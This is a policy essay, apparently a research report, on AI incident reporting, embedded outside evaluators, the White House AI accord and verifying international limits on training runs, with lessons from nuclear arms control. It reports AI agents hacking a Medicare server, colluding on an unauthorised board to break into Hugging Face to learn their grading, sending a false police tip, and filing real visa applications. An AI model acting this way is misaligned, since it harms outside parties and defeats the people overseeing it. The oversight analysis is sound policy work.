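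OpenAI's security staff had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of training and test runs. On 10 September the company e-mailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for tips from the public. The agency's staff noticed the e-mail almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after the e-mail arrived.

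The delay had three parts: up to 54 days before OpenAI documented the breach, at least 29 more before it told Australia, and another nine before the news reached the top of the government. Counted from 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have required a report by 15 August, 26 days before the actual e-mail, and a 15-day deadline by 27 August, 14 days before it. Neither deadline would have helped OpenAI find the breach sooner.

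A company can also delay a deadline if it decides when the countdown starts. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. If the rule counted from when a company confirms an incident, OpenAI could have waited for that reason without missing either deadline. Counting from the first reasonable suspicion would make such delays harder but lead to more false alarms.

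Companies need better monitoring to detect incidents earlier. Kwon said OpenAI had begun to watch training runs in real time and had then been able to tell the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. Anthropic had a similar problem in the United States, where it took longer to detect an incident than to report it. One of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the company detected this in late September and informed the police in early October.

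SB 53 was in force during the Medicare breach but probably didn't cover it. Three of its four kinds of "critical safety incident" require death, injury or harm from a "catastrophic risk", which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. In the published account, the agent exploited a weakness in someone else's server, and nothing suggests that it deceived OpenAI. Even if investigators found that it had, they would still have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

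Even if SB 53 had applied, OpenAI would have owed its report to California. Officials there may pass reports to the federal government, the state legislature, the governor or other state agencies. That list does not include foreign governments or victims.

New York's law had not yet taken effect. The EU's reporting duty covers serious harm, such as deaths or major disruption of critical infrastructure, and this breach seems to have caused none. Australian law requires organisations to report some losses of personal information, but OpenAI says the agent took none. Prosecutors would also struggle to use a computer-crime law that requires a person to have intended the unauthorised access. The Australian government was still reviewing whether the breach was illegal. It was also considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI told the inquiry it would welcome.

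These laws require companies to report only incidents that are close to disasters. That keeps the number of reports manageable, but it leaves out accidents that cause little damage yet reveal a lot about what a model may do next. Kwon agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach if OpenAI had not told it.

### What outsiders learned about the Hugging Face attack

A larger accident in July gave outside investigators a chance to show what they could add. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

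METR and another research group, Redwood Research, then examined what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to want mainly to understand how the scoring program worked and were less interested in stealing the answers, whereas press accounts described them as trying to cheat on a test.

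Hugging Face could have found traces of the intrusion on its own servers, but the agents' reasoning was in OpenAI's records. Their motive also affects the remedy. If the agents had only wanted the answers, OpenAI could have fixed the problem by storing the answers somewhere safer. But their willingness to break into a company to learn how they were being graded suggests a problem with what training rewards, which a more secure answer key wouldn't solve.

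Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to work inside AI companies. They used to receive a finished model shortly before its release, but the Hugging Face attack arose much earlier in development, so tests of the final model couldn't have caught it. Apollo has an interest in this argument because it evaluates AI models and wants to work inside the companies, but the dates support it. Under a rule that requires testing only before public release, the tests would have missed both this attack and the Medicare breach, since internal agents carried out both.

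For such investigations, METR proposes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. These methods can explain a known accident, but finding unknown ones takes far more resources. Information Age reported that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents and said it was using about 7,000 chips to search 50 petabytes of records. The US government's office for testing AI receives $10 million a year, which would pay for less than 20 days of that search. An outsider can't realistically repeat the whole search, but can check a sample of the company's work or plant incidents to test whether the company's search program finds them.

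### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a team from METR had started to get the same kind of access as an employee and would publish its own risk assessments. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic wants evaluators to know as much about a developer's systems as the developer does, and to publish reasoned conclusions when the evidence is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to share.

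OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Six people from Apollo will work within OpenAI for four months, testing claims such as "Training did not incentivize subversion", where subversion means a model secretly working against its developer. METR will examine OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training through rewards, for misbehaviour that the company's own monitors may have missed. The other two organisations are Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

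He welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of what Sam Altman promised, because each evaluator gets access only to selected material for a particular project. An employee who noticed something odd could check other records and ask colleagues about it, but an evaluator with a fixed list of records can't do this unless OpenAI agrees to extend the list.

Evaluators' freedom to publish has been just as contentious. Amodei said in September that they should publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control as of 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before could decide what to publish, but it reserved the right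 to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve whole reports but would redact confidential information.

Apollo's agreement with OpenAI is an example of such a compromise. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions limit its conclusions. If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo may publish it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers would know that evidence was missing, though not what it was.

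The companies also choose their evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic says an evaluator should not own equity in the company it assesses or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic, but Anthropic pays for the evaluation, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter cited by Tom's Guide, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

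Financial auditing has long had the same problem. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding huge debts. In 2002 Congress barred auditors from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, made independent board members responsible for hiring them, and created a public body to inspect their work. Companies still pay for their audits. AI developers could likewise pay for their evaluations with less risk of bias if someone else chose the evaluators and checked their work. SB 813 bars payment that depends on the result, but it lets the developer choose its evaluator and decide whether to rehire it.

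Evaluators also need employees to talk to them. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni wrote that his former colleagues were afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, such fear would weaken an evaluation that relies on interviews.

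California's whistleblower protections probably would not cover an employee who reports concerns to an outside evaluator. SB 53 forbids large developers from punishing employees responsible for managing critical safety risks if they report a serious danger, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. It also requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, but it does not include outside evaluators among the protected recipients. Legislators could add them, perhaps only those bound by confidentiality, so that employees could speak freely to them without gaining a general right to disclose trade secrets.

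### The White House Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The federal rules are voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (the owner of xAI). Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a law firm's analysis, describes the accord's four layers. Internal controls monitor models during training and use, including for attempts to hack other systems. An internal team makes sure the controls work and fixes problems. An independent external auditor assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board of directors oversees the team and the auditor.

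The companies and the government met again on 3 December to set dates, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported. By 31 December 2026, the companies are to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce a process for introducing the internal controls. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date to review compliance, according to the White House statement quoted by Reuters.

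On this schedule, companies may hire their auditors a month before there are any minimum standards to audit against. Because the standards are internal, an auditor could truthfully report that a company had met an undemanding one. Still, the public can use the dates to see whether the companies have done what they promised.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism, but breaking a promise could still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has often taken action against companies for deceiving customers by breaking published privacy promises. It could try the same with safety promises, and it is already investigating several AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The companies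 also promised in the Accord to meet regularly to set standards, which may expose them to antitrust claims. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

In October, Trump also created the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about mid-February 2027, to recommend how the government should handle AI. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches and other incidents. The group did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, but two days later Clayton said in an interview that it was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026).

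His example was an accident at Anthropic. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website. Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Anthropic itself reported this to the government.

The day after the group's first meeting, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that would cover such an event. Hoefer explains that a "control incident" occurs when an agent, without being told to, takes significant action that compromises the limits its operator has set, even if nobody outside the company is affected. It doesn't count if an attacker tricked the agent into misbehaving. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have led to a control incident. Under the guidance, companies should keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and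 should find an incident's root cause and strengthen their controls before resuming work.

The Medicare breach would probably qualify as a control incident under the voluntary guidance, which is broader than SB 53. SB 53 has legal force but covers only the worst outcomes. Combining the two would give a regulator many more reports to learn from and some way to punish companies that don't report.

Hoefer sees a serious difficulty with more reporting. Like the results of safety tests, a candid report can become evidence against the company, because it records what failed and when engineers knew. A company that expects its report to be used in court will have its lawyers write it. American aviation has a partial solution. Since the 1970s, pilots who accidentally break a rule have usually been able to avoid a penalty by reporting it within ten days to a system run by NASA, which doesn't regulate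 them. An AI law could similarly waive fines for accidental breaches that companies report promptly. Victims could still sue, but they would have to prove their case from the company's original records, not the report.

Lawsuits alone would not fill this gap. Clayton said of AI that hacks websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," and the Super Intelligence Force is considering how existing liability laws apply. But courts mostly award compensation for proven losses. Twenty incomplete visa applications cost the government very little, so the threat of a lawsuit gives a developer only a weak reason to prevent more of them.

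The government's ability to check what companies report has declined. CAISI, which the administration has renamed to include "Super Intelligence", has no permanent director and has stopped publishing its research. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) cites two former government officials who say that officials at CAISI were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political influence over CAISI's findings, though others think closer ties to the White House could bring it more funding.

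Congress could make the duties binding. Anthropic has circulated a draft federal bill that would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department, review each large developer regularly and report imminent catastrophic risks within 72 hours. Only a federal judge could halt a model, and only if the department requested it and the danger met roughly the same threshold as in SB 53. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) notes that none of the accidents disclosed so far comes close to that threshold. The bill would also override some state laws, so its effect on accountability depends on which ones.

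After the November elections, Wiblin sees signs of very large majorities for whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting (*A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*). Majorities that large may be necessary because Trump could veto a bill. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will have 56 senators and at least 250 representatives. Even if all of them voted to override a veto, they would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to join them.

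### Supplying facts for an international agreement

AI developers could report to international inspectors through their own governments, as chemical companies do, but current laws don't require much of the information that a treaty on training runs would need. California requires a developer to publish a new model's release date, languages and intended uses, among other things, but not the compute used to train it, the number of chips or the training sites.

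The EU comes closer, since a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model reaches 10²⁵ FLOP. The developer's technical documentation, which the AI Office can request, must also include the compute used in training. An American developer near California's threshold already has to count its operations to know whether SB 53 applies, so adding the total to its report would take little extra work. SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, beginning by 1 January 2027, and to aim for definitions that people other than the developer can verify.

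Incident reports could also help the US and China agree on which accidents are worth a warning, as their incident channel requires. From January 2027, California must publish an annual summary of the critical incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. If states also collected reports of control incidents and near-misses, negotiators could base their definition on real cases. They could agree, for example, that an agent breaking into a foreign government's server always calls for a warning within 72 hours, even if it took nothing valuable.

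A Chinese official would have little reason to accept an American company's word that it had complied, or the word of an auditor the company had chosen. Outside evaluators would be more useful to a treaty if both governments had approved them and they used the same methods everywhere. METR's work at Anthropic and OpenAI is a small step in that direction. To protect trade secrets, companies have discussed barring evaluators from working at two laboratories at once, but that would make consistent comparisons harder.

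National security exemptions are a harder limit to remove. SB 53 excludes the federal government's lawful activities from its definition of catastrophic risk, and lets developers redact published documents to protect national security. Developers must describe and justify the redactions where they can, and keep the full text for five years. The EU AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. These exemptions cover much of what a rival would most want to check, and no state legislature or company can remove them to satisfy a treaty.

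Governments also buy from the companies they supervise. The Pentagon buys AI, and it penalised Anthropic for restricting how the military could use its models. A Pentagon under secretary is now designing the system through which developers will report accidents. An office that awards no contracts would have less reason to overlook an accident at a favoured supplier, or to use an accident against a company that had refused the government's terms.

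## How much certainty is enough, and what follows a violation

Companies can't report what they failed to notice, and inspectors can search only the places they know about, so any agreement on AI will leave some doubt about compliance. Governments have to decide how much doubt they can accept and how they will respond to a violation.

### Why nobody can prove that nothing is hidden

An inspector can prove a violation by finding an undeclared cluster of chips, but a search that finds nothing shows only that there was nothing in the places searched. *The politics of verification*, a 1985 study from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), treats this as a limit of logic that better instruments can't remove. Harack and colleagues quote US Secretary of State George Shultz, who testified in 1988 that there was "no such thing as absolute, 100 percent verification" but considered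 the INF Treaty's procedures effective.

Shultz was describing adequate verification, which means checking that is good enough for the parties to accept the remaining risk of undetected cheating. How good it has to be depends partly on how much a party could gain by cheating. Jerome Wiesner, President Kennedy's science adviser, argued in 1961 that inspections should become stricter as arsenals shrink, because a few hidden nuclear weapons matter more when each side has fewer. By the same reasoning, a secret training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would matter much more if all other developers had stopped training than if they were openly doing larger runs.

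SIPRI found that the demand for inspections rose as arsenals grew after 1961, because suspicion had grown along with them. Wiesner's reasoning implied that the demand would fall. Yet governments have often accepted no checks at all. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University, studied 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that 40% of the weapons they regulate have no oversight.

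According to *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, AI research is harder to detect than its historical analogues because it needs relatively few chips. A government that insists on near-certain detection of secret research is therefore in effect rejecting any limit on AI research.

Collecting more evidence doesn't always reduce suspicion. SIPRI describes an experiment in which student supervisors could watch one worker closely but not another. Both workers produced the same amount, yet almost all the supervisors trusted the unwatched one more, since the other might have worked only because someone was watching. In the late 1950s, some American politicians took the lack of evidence of a large Soviet missile force as a sign that one was about to appear.

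### Three inspections or seven

The talks on a comprehensive nuclear test ban show how a disagreement about acceptable doubt can prevent a treaty. By the early 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union were arguing about how many visits foreign inspectors could make each year to the sites of suspicious tremors. The United States usually proposed 20, according to Burr and Montford's *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (2003). That number came from a plan to sample a fifth of the unidentified seismic events on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such events a year.

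The Americans later came down to between eight and ten, and then to seven. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered two or three, after his government had for a time refused any. The two sides also disagreed about what the Americans had offered. Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev that his own ambassador had mentioned only a number between eight and ten. In April 1963 the State Department was still denying that it had meant to suggest two to four, according to the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy*.

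A simple calculation shows how much the difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose the Soviet Union hid ten tests among 100 unidentified events in a year, and inspectors chose events at random.

| Inspections a year | Chance of visiting at least one of ten secret tests | Chance of visiting a single secret test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 3% |
| 7 | 53% | 7% |
| 20 | 90% | 20% |

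Real inspectors would have done better by choosing the most suspicious events. Seven inspections are clearly better than three, but whether a 53% chance is adequate and a 27% chance inadequate depends on how much harm a few secret tests could do and how much a government wants the treaty, not on seismology. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, thought the United States would be at greater risk without a treaty than with one. The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought only energetic testing could give the country superiority in all areas of nuclear weapons technology.

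Scientists couldn't settle for the politicians whether a nuclear test ban could be verified. *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (Barth, 1998) explains that American and Soviet scientists at a technical conference in the late 1950s disagreed along national lines about what instruments could detect and how to interpret the data. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs that he objected to inspectors because they would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was, a concern that had little to do with seismology. The treaty of August 1963 did not cover underground tests, the only kind that seemed to need inspectors.

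Gallagher (1990), in *The politics of verification and the control of nuclear tests, 1945-1980*, argues that opponents of arms control make verification problems worse to block agreement. In her account, governments agree on verification when the important players at home and abroad want a treaty and think the checks won't be too burdensome. One concern in the test-ban debate was that a state might hide a test by setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity, which weakens the seismic signal. Daley notes that this danger was real, but that opponents emphasised the assumptions most favourable to a cheat and treated any remaining possibility of cheating as disqualifying. The 1993 article *The politics of verification: Limiting the testing of nuclear weapons* likewise accuses them of presenting ordinary uncertainty in seismic monitoring as a fatal flaw.

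The Reagan administration later said that a comprehensive ban was not a priority even if it could be satisfactorily verified. This supports Gallagher's view that verification was not the only objection. But sceptics can be right to worry about cheating. The United States accepted a ban on biological weapons that had no provision for inspections, and the Soviet Union violated it on a huge scale.

Some opponents in the AI debate object openly to the limit itself. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues that counting and capping suits weapons but not a general-purpose technology, and that slowing other countries down would benefit China. No improvement in verification would answer the second objection. Asking critics before a verification trial what result would satisfy them is one way to identify objections that engineers could answer.

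### How fear of spying and demands for proof can feed each other

Daley considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance, to give each side warning of the other's progress rather than to cap it. He expects three familiar problems to reinforce one another. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves them less sure that it is complying. Opponents in the other country use that doubt to demand stronger proof, which requires more access and so increases the fear of spying. Advances in AI could speed up this cycle, because the same software might find both a forbidden training run and a laboratory's secrets in the inspectors' records.

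The cycle can be avoided. Between 1961 and 1963 the United States reduced its demand from 20 inspections to seven, although the Soviet Union had not become more open. Kennedy wanted a treaty and was prepared to accept more doubt to get one. Daley also assumes that both governments want warning, and accepts that a leader who expects a lasting monopoly would have little reason to take part, however good the monitoring.

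Daley's remedy is "filterability", the ability to separate the signal of compliance from all other information. To check a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, inspectors might need only a yes or no from each site. But these answers can still reveal too much if inspectors ask about every group of chips every hour, because the pattern would show the laboratory's schedule. He therefore wants engineers to test what repeated questions reveal and what a rival could learn by combining the answers with other data. He would also limit how long inspectors keep data.

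Nuclear physicists have built something similar for a narrower task. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) describes a way to compare a warhead with a "golden copy", an object that inspectors have already confirmed is genuine. The equipment counts only neutrons that arrive within set time windows, which limits what inspectors can learn. The signal path contains no software or programmable components, so neither side has to search it for hidden code. The experiment is good evidence that engineers can give inspectors the measurement they need without revealing the secret when they measure one fixed object for one purpose. But a data centre runs many kinds of work, and its operator keeps changing the software.

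Filterability is still unproven for a whole AI agreement, and it can't control what intelligence agencies infer from satellite images, job advertisements or power use. Harack is more hopeful that new tools could make AI rules credible without exposing secrets. Trials could show whether that hope is justified, if the testers measured leaked information as carefully as detected violations.

Daley also wants the parties to agree on how to test doubts about verification. They would decide in advance which kinds of cheating to test, disclose who paid for the tests, and have independent teams repeat them. A panel with access to secret information could then publish its conclusions and margins of error without explaining how to evade detection. If a critic proposed a new way to cheat, the panel could test whether it worked. The panel would help only if both governments trusted it more than American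 and Soviet scientists trusted each other's data in the 1950s.

### Combined checks and false alarms

Several imperfect checks can be much better than one. If three independent checks each detect a violation half the time, all three miss it only 12.5% of the time:

1 − (1 − 0.5)³ = 0.875

Together, the checks detect a violation 87.5% of the time, provided they fail independently and all apply to that violation. Baker and colleagues warn that a cheat will choose whichever route inspectors cover least well. If inspectors have an 87.5% chance of detecting a hidden run at a declared site but only a 30% chance of finding a secret site, a careful cheat will build the secret site, and the system's overall chance of detecting the violation will be about 30%.

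False alarms are the other difficulty. Suppose one of 200 sites is cheating. A check catches a cheating site 90% of the time and wrongly flags 5% of honest sites. On average it flags 0.9 guilty sites and 199 × 0.05, or about 10, honest ones. The probability that a flagged site is guilty is

0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 9.95) ≈ 8%

The check is accurate, but honest sites vastly outnumber guilty ones, so it would flag ten sites even if nobody were cheating. Inspectors can reduce these false alarms by combining it with other equally accurate, independent checks.

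| When inspectors treat a site as suspicious | Chance of catching the guilty site | Honest sites flagged, on average | Share of flagged sites that are guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check flags it | 90% | 10 | 8% |
| Any of three checks flags it | 99.9% | 28 | 3% |
| Two checks both flag it | 81% | 0.5 | 62% |
| Three checks all flag it | 73% | 0.02 | 97% |

Inspectors could use a sensitive check to decide where to look, and different, more precise checks to decide whether someone has cheated. A single flag should lead inspectors to ask questions before anyone is penalized. Repeating the original check may not help, since unusual but legitimate software could set it off every time.

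With this many false alarms, follow-up inspections also have to be routine. If inspectors ran the first check every quarter, they would follow up on more than 40 sites a year, nearly all of them honest. If the parties treated each visit as an accusation, the agreement would soon be in trouble. Members of the chemical weapons treaty have never used their right to request a challenge inspection, perhaps partly because a request would be seen as an accusation. Each visit may also expose an honest operator's secrets, so it should reveal as little as possible unless the evidence of a violation gets stronger.

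### How much time a warning leaves

A violation discovered too late may be impossible to reverse. A state or company that appears to comply could acquire a forbidden capability before others can respond, which is called breakout. To prevent it, inspectors have to detect and confirm the violation, and governments have to act, before the violator finishes. The IAEA takes this into account when it sets its detection deadlines.

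The earlier site with 10,000 chips needs 29 days for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose a sensor raises an alarm on day 10 and the operator has three days to explain. Inspectors get in after another four and a half days, the longest delay the chemical weapons treaty allows for a challenge inspection, and need three days to confirm the violation. Governments would then have eight or nine days left to stop the run. A site with 100,000 chips would have finished the same run in three days, before the sensor raised the alarm.

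Even stopping a training run late may achieve little. Developers save the model's parameters along the way, so a run interrupted near the end leaves a model that may be almost as capable as the finished one. The model can also be copied quickly. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, which a cable carrying 100 billion bits per second can transfer in under three minutes.

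A state can withdraw a forbidden missile and inspectors can watch workers destroy it, but no inspector can confirm that a state has destroyed every copy of a model. A remaining copy also needs few chips to run. Twenty-five H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, would have just enough memory to hold the model in this example. Other governments could still make it harder to run millions of copies, and they could prepare defences or train a rival model, but they couldn't restore the situation before the violation.

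Daley concludes that an agreement needs evidence from chips while training is under way, a quick procedure for challenges and consequences settled in advance.

### Four violations and what governments did about them

Four cases from nuclear and chemical arms control show how the response to a violation can fail even when detection succeeds. They can't show how often detection fails, because undiscovered violations aren't in the record.

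In 1992 North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on one occasion. Plutonium slowly produces americium as it ages, so inspectors could use their samples to estimate when it had been separated, and the samples indicated several occasions. American satellite images also showed two sites that seemed to hold undeclared nuclear waste. The IAEA demanded a special inspection, which *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* cites as an example of inspectors acting on a state's intelligence. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

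The inspectors detected North Korea's false declaration within months, though they couldn't tell how much plutonium was missing. The UN Security Council asked North Korea to comply but imposed no sanctions. In 1994 the United States negotiated a freeze on plutonium production in exchange for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. The freeze lasted until 2002, when the deal collapsed over American accusations of secret uranium enrichment. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. The response delayed the plutonium programme by about eight years but did not end it.

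The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment so that it would need about a year, instead of two or three months, to make enough material for one bomb. In return, other governments lifted sanctions. IAEA inspectors found that Iran was keeping to the limits, but the United States withdrew in 2018. Perkovich argues in *No Losers* that American withdrawals from this and other agreements have made many countries doubt whether the United States is a trustworthy partner. Iran began to exceed the limits in 2019, mostly in the open, so detecting the violations was not the problem.

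The Iran nuclear deal had an unusual rule for restoring UN sanctions. A participant could complain of serious non-compliance, and the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return. Britain, France and Germany used the rule in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in late September. Russia and China called this legally invalid. By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and inspectors had lost track of about 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. The rule could not make every country apply the sanctions or restore the inspectors' access.

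In 2014, the United States publicly accused Russia of having tested a ground-launched cruise missile forbidden by the INF Treaty. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so the evidence came from American intelligence. According to US officials, Russia had tested the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher and over short distances from a mobile one. Each test could look lawful by itself, but together they helped Russia develop a forbidden weapon. An AI developer could similarly divide a forbidden training run into pieces that each looked permissible.

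Russia denied the violation and began deploying the missile. The United States raised the matter in private and in the treaty's commission, imposed sanctions on two Russian companies, and withdrew in 2019. Withdrawal freed the United States to build similar missiles but left Russia with the ones it had. An earlier dispute, over a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 treaty on missile defences, ended better. American officials complained for years while both countries stayed in the treaty, and in 1989 the Soviet government admitted the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar. It was trying to improve relations with the United States at the time, whereas Russia in 2019 was not.

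After a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people in 2013, the United States threatened Syria with air strikes. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention under Russian and American pressure and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of declared chemicals, but it kept others. Investigators from the UN and the OPCW blamed the Syrian government for a sarin attack that killed more than 80 people in April 2017. That November, Russia vetoed an extension of their mandate.

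American missiles struck a Syrian air base within days of the attack, months before the investigators reported. Members of the convention later gave the OPCW authority to identify attackers, and suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. Threats of force had earlier helped to remove most of the declared stock, but neither the strikes nor the investigations ended the violations. Investigators were able to identify Syria as responsible, but a powerful ally protected it from action by the Security Council.

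Egel and Vaynman (2021) point out in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* that few states followed the North Korean or Syrian example. They warn against ending an agreement whenever a party breaks it, because the other parties then lose its remaining limits and the information it provides. This advice suits violations that a state can correct later, such as the Krasnoyarsk radar. It is less reassuring if one secretly trained model could give a lasting advantage.

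### Who could respond to a violation involving AI

Baker and colleagues propose responding to ambiguous evidence with measures that become more severe as suspicion grows, beginning with a request for clarification. Their options for a serious breach range from sanctions to military force. The table lists who would have to act.

| Response | Who could carry it out | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
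| Ask for an explanation | A joint commission of the parties | The suspect can stall |
| Inspect the site more closely | The agreement's inspectors, if the host admits them | Exposes more secrets |
| Switch off the suspect chips | The host government, or locks in the hardware | Costly if the operator is honest |
| Penalise the company | National regulators and courts | Little use if the government ordered the violation |
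| Withhold chips, market access or shared AI benefits | Exporters and trading partners | Works only if the violator needs them |
| Stop complying as well | The other parties | May end the agreement |
| Launch a cyber or military attack | Armed forces and intelligence agencies | Could start a war |

A temporary shutdown is the quickest way to prevent further damage at a known site. Baker and colleagues use a price of $2 per hour for an H100. At that price, a week's shutdown would cost a site with 10,000 chips about $3.4 million, and shutting down all ten honest sites in the earlier example would cost about $34 million. Governments might be less reluctant to order a shutdown if they compensated operators that turned out to be innocent.

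Inspectors would also need to know whether a company had acted alone. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud providers and governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice. A government that promptly reported a company would probably not be its accomplice. If the government said nothing about a very large training run, other states would have grounds to suspect it, though it might just have been incompetent.

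Refusing an inspection could itself count as a violation, but Iraq's obstruction before 2003 is a warning against treating refusal as proof of something worse. Keeping the suspect chips switched off until inspectors got in would be a proportionate response, because it would protect the other parties without assuming guilt.

These steps are easier to carry out if governments settle them before a crisis. The Alva Myrdal Centre thinks reporting duties and agreed triggers would transfer to AI more easily than deep access to models and data. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) recommends starting with an incomplete system that has the authority to close its gaps quickly once governments are willing. Under such a system, a second independent alarm could automatically entitle inspectors to visit within 24 hours.

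Serious penalties would be hardest to impose on the United States and China, since both can veto action by the Security Council. An AI agreement could apply the principle behind the Iranian sanctions rule by making permission to operate a large site expire every quarter unless inspectors renewed it. Neither government could then protect a violator by blocking a vote. But a hostile inspector could close a rival's data centres by refusing renewal, so each government would want a neutral body to review refusals.

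The United States has already barred China from buying its best chips, so it can't threaten to withhold them. It could offer to relax those controls, then restore them after a violation. China has little control over American companies' supply of AI chips, though it could restrict exports of rare earths and other materials. The most credible threat against either country may be that the other would resume unrestricted development. That threat would deter a violation only if the other country could detect it in time to catch up.
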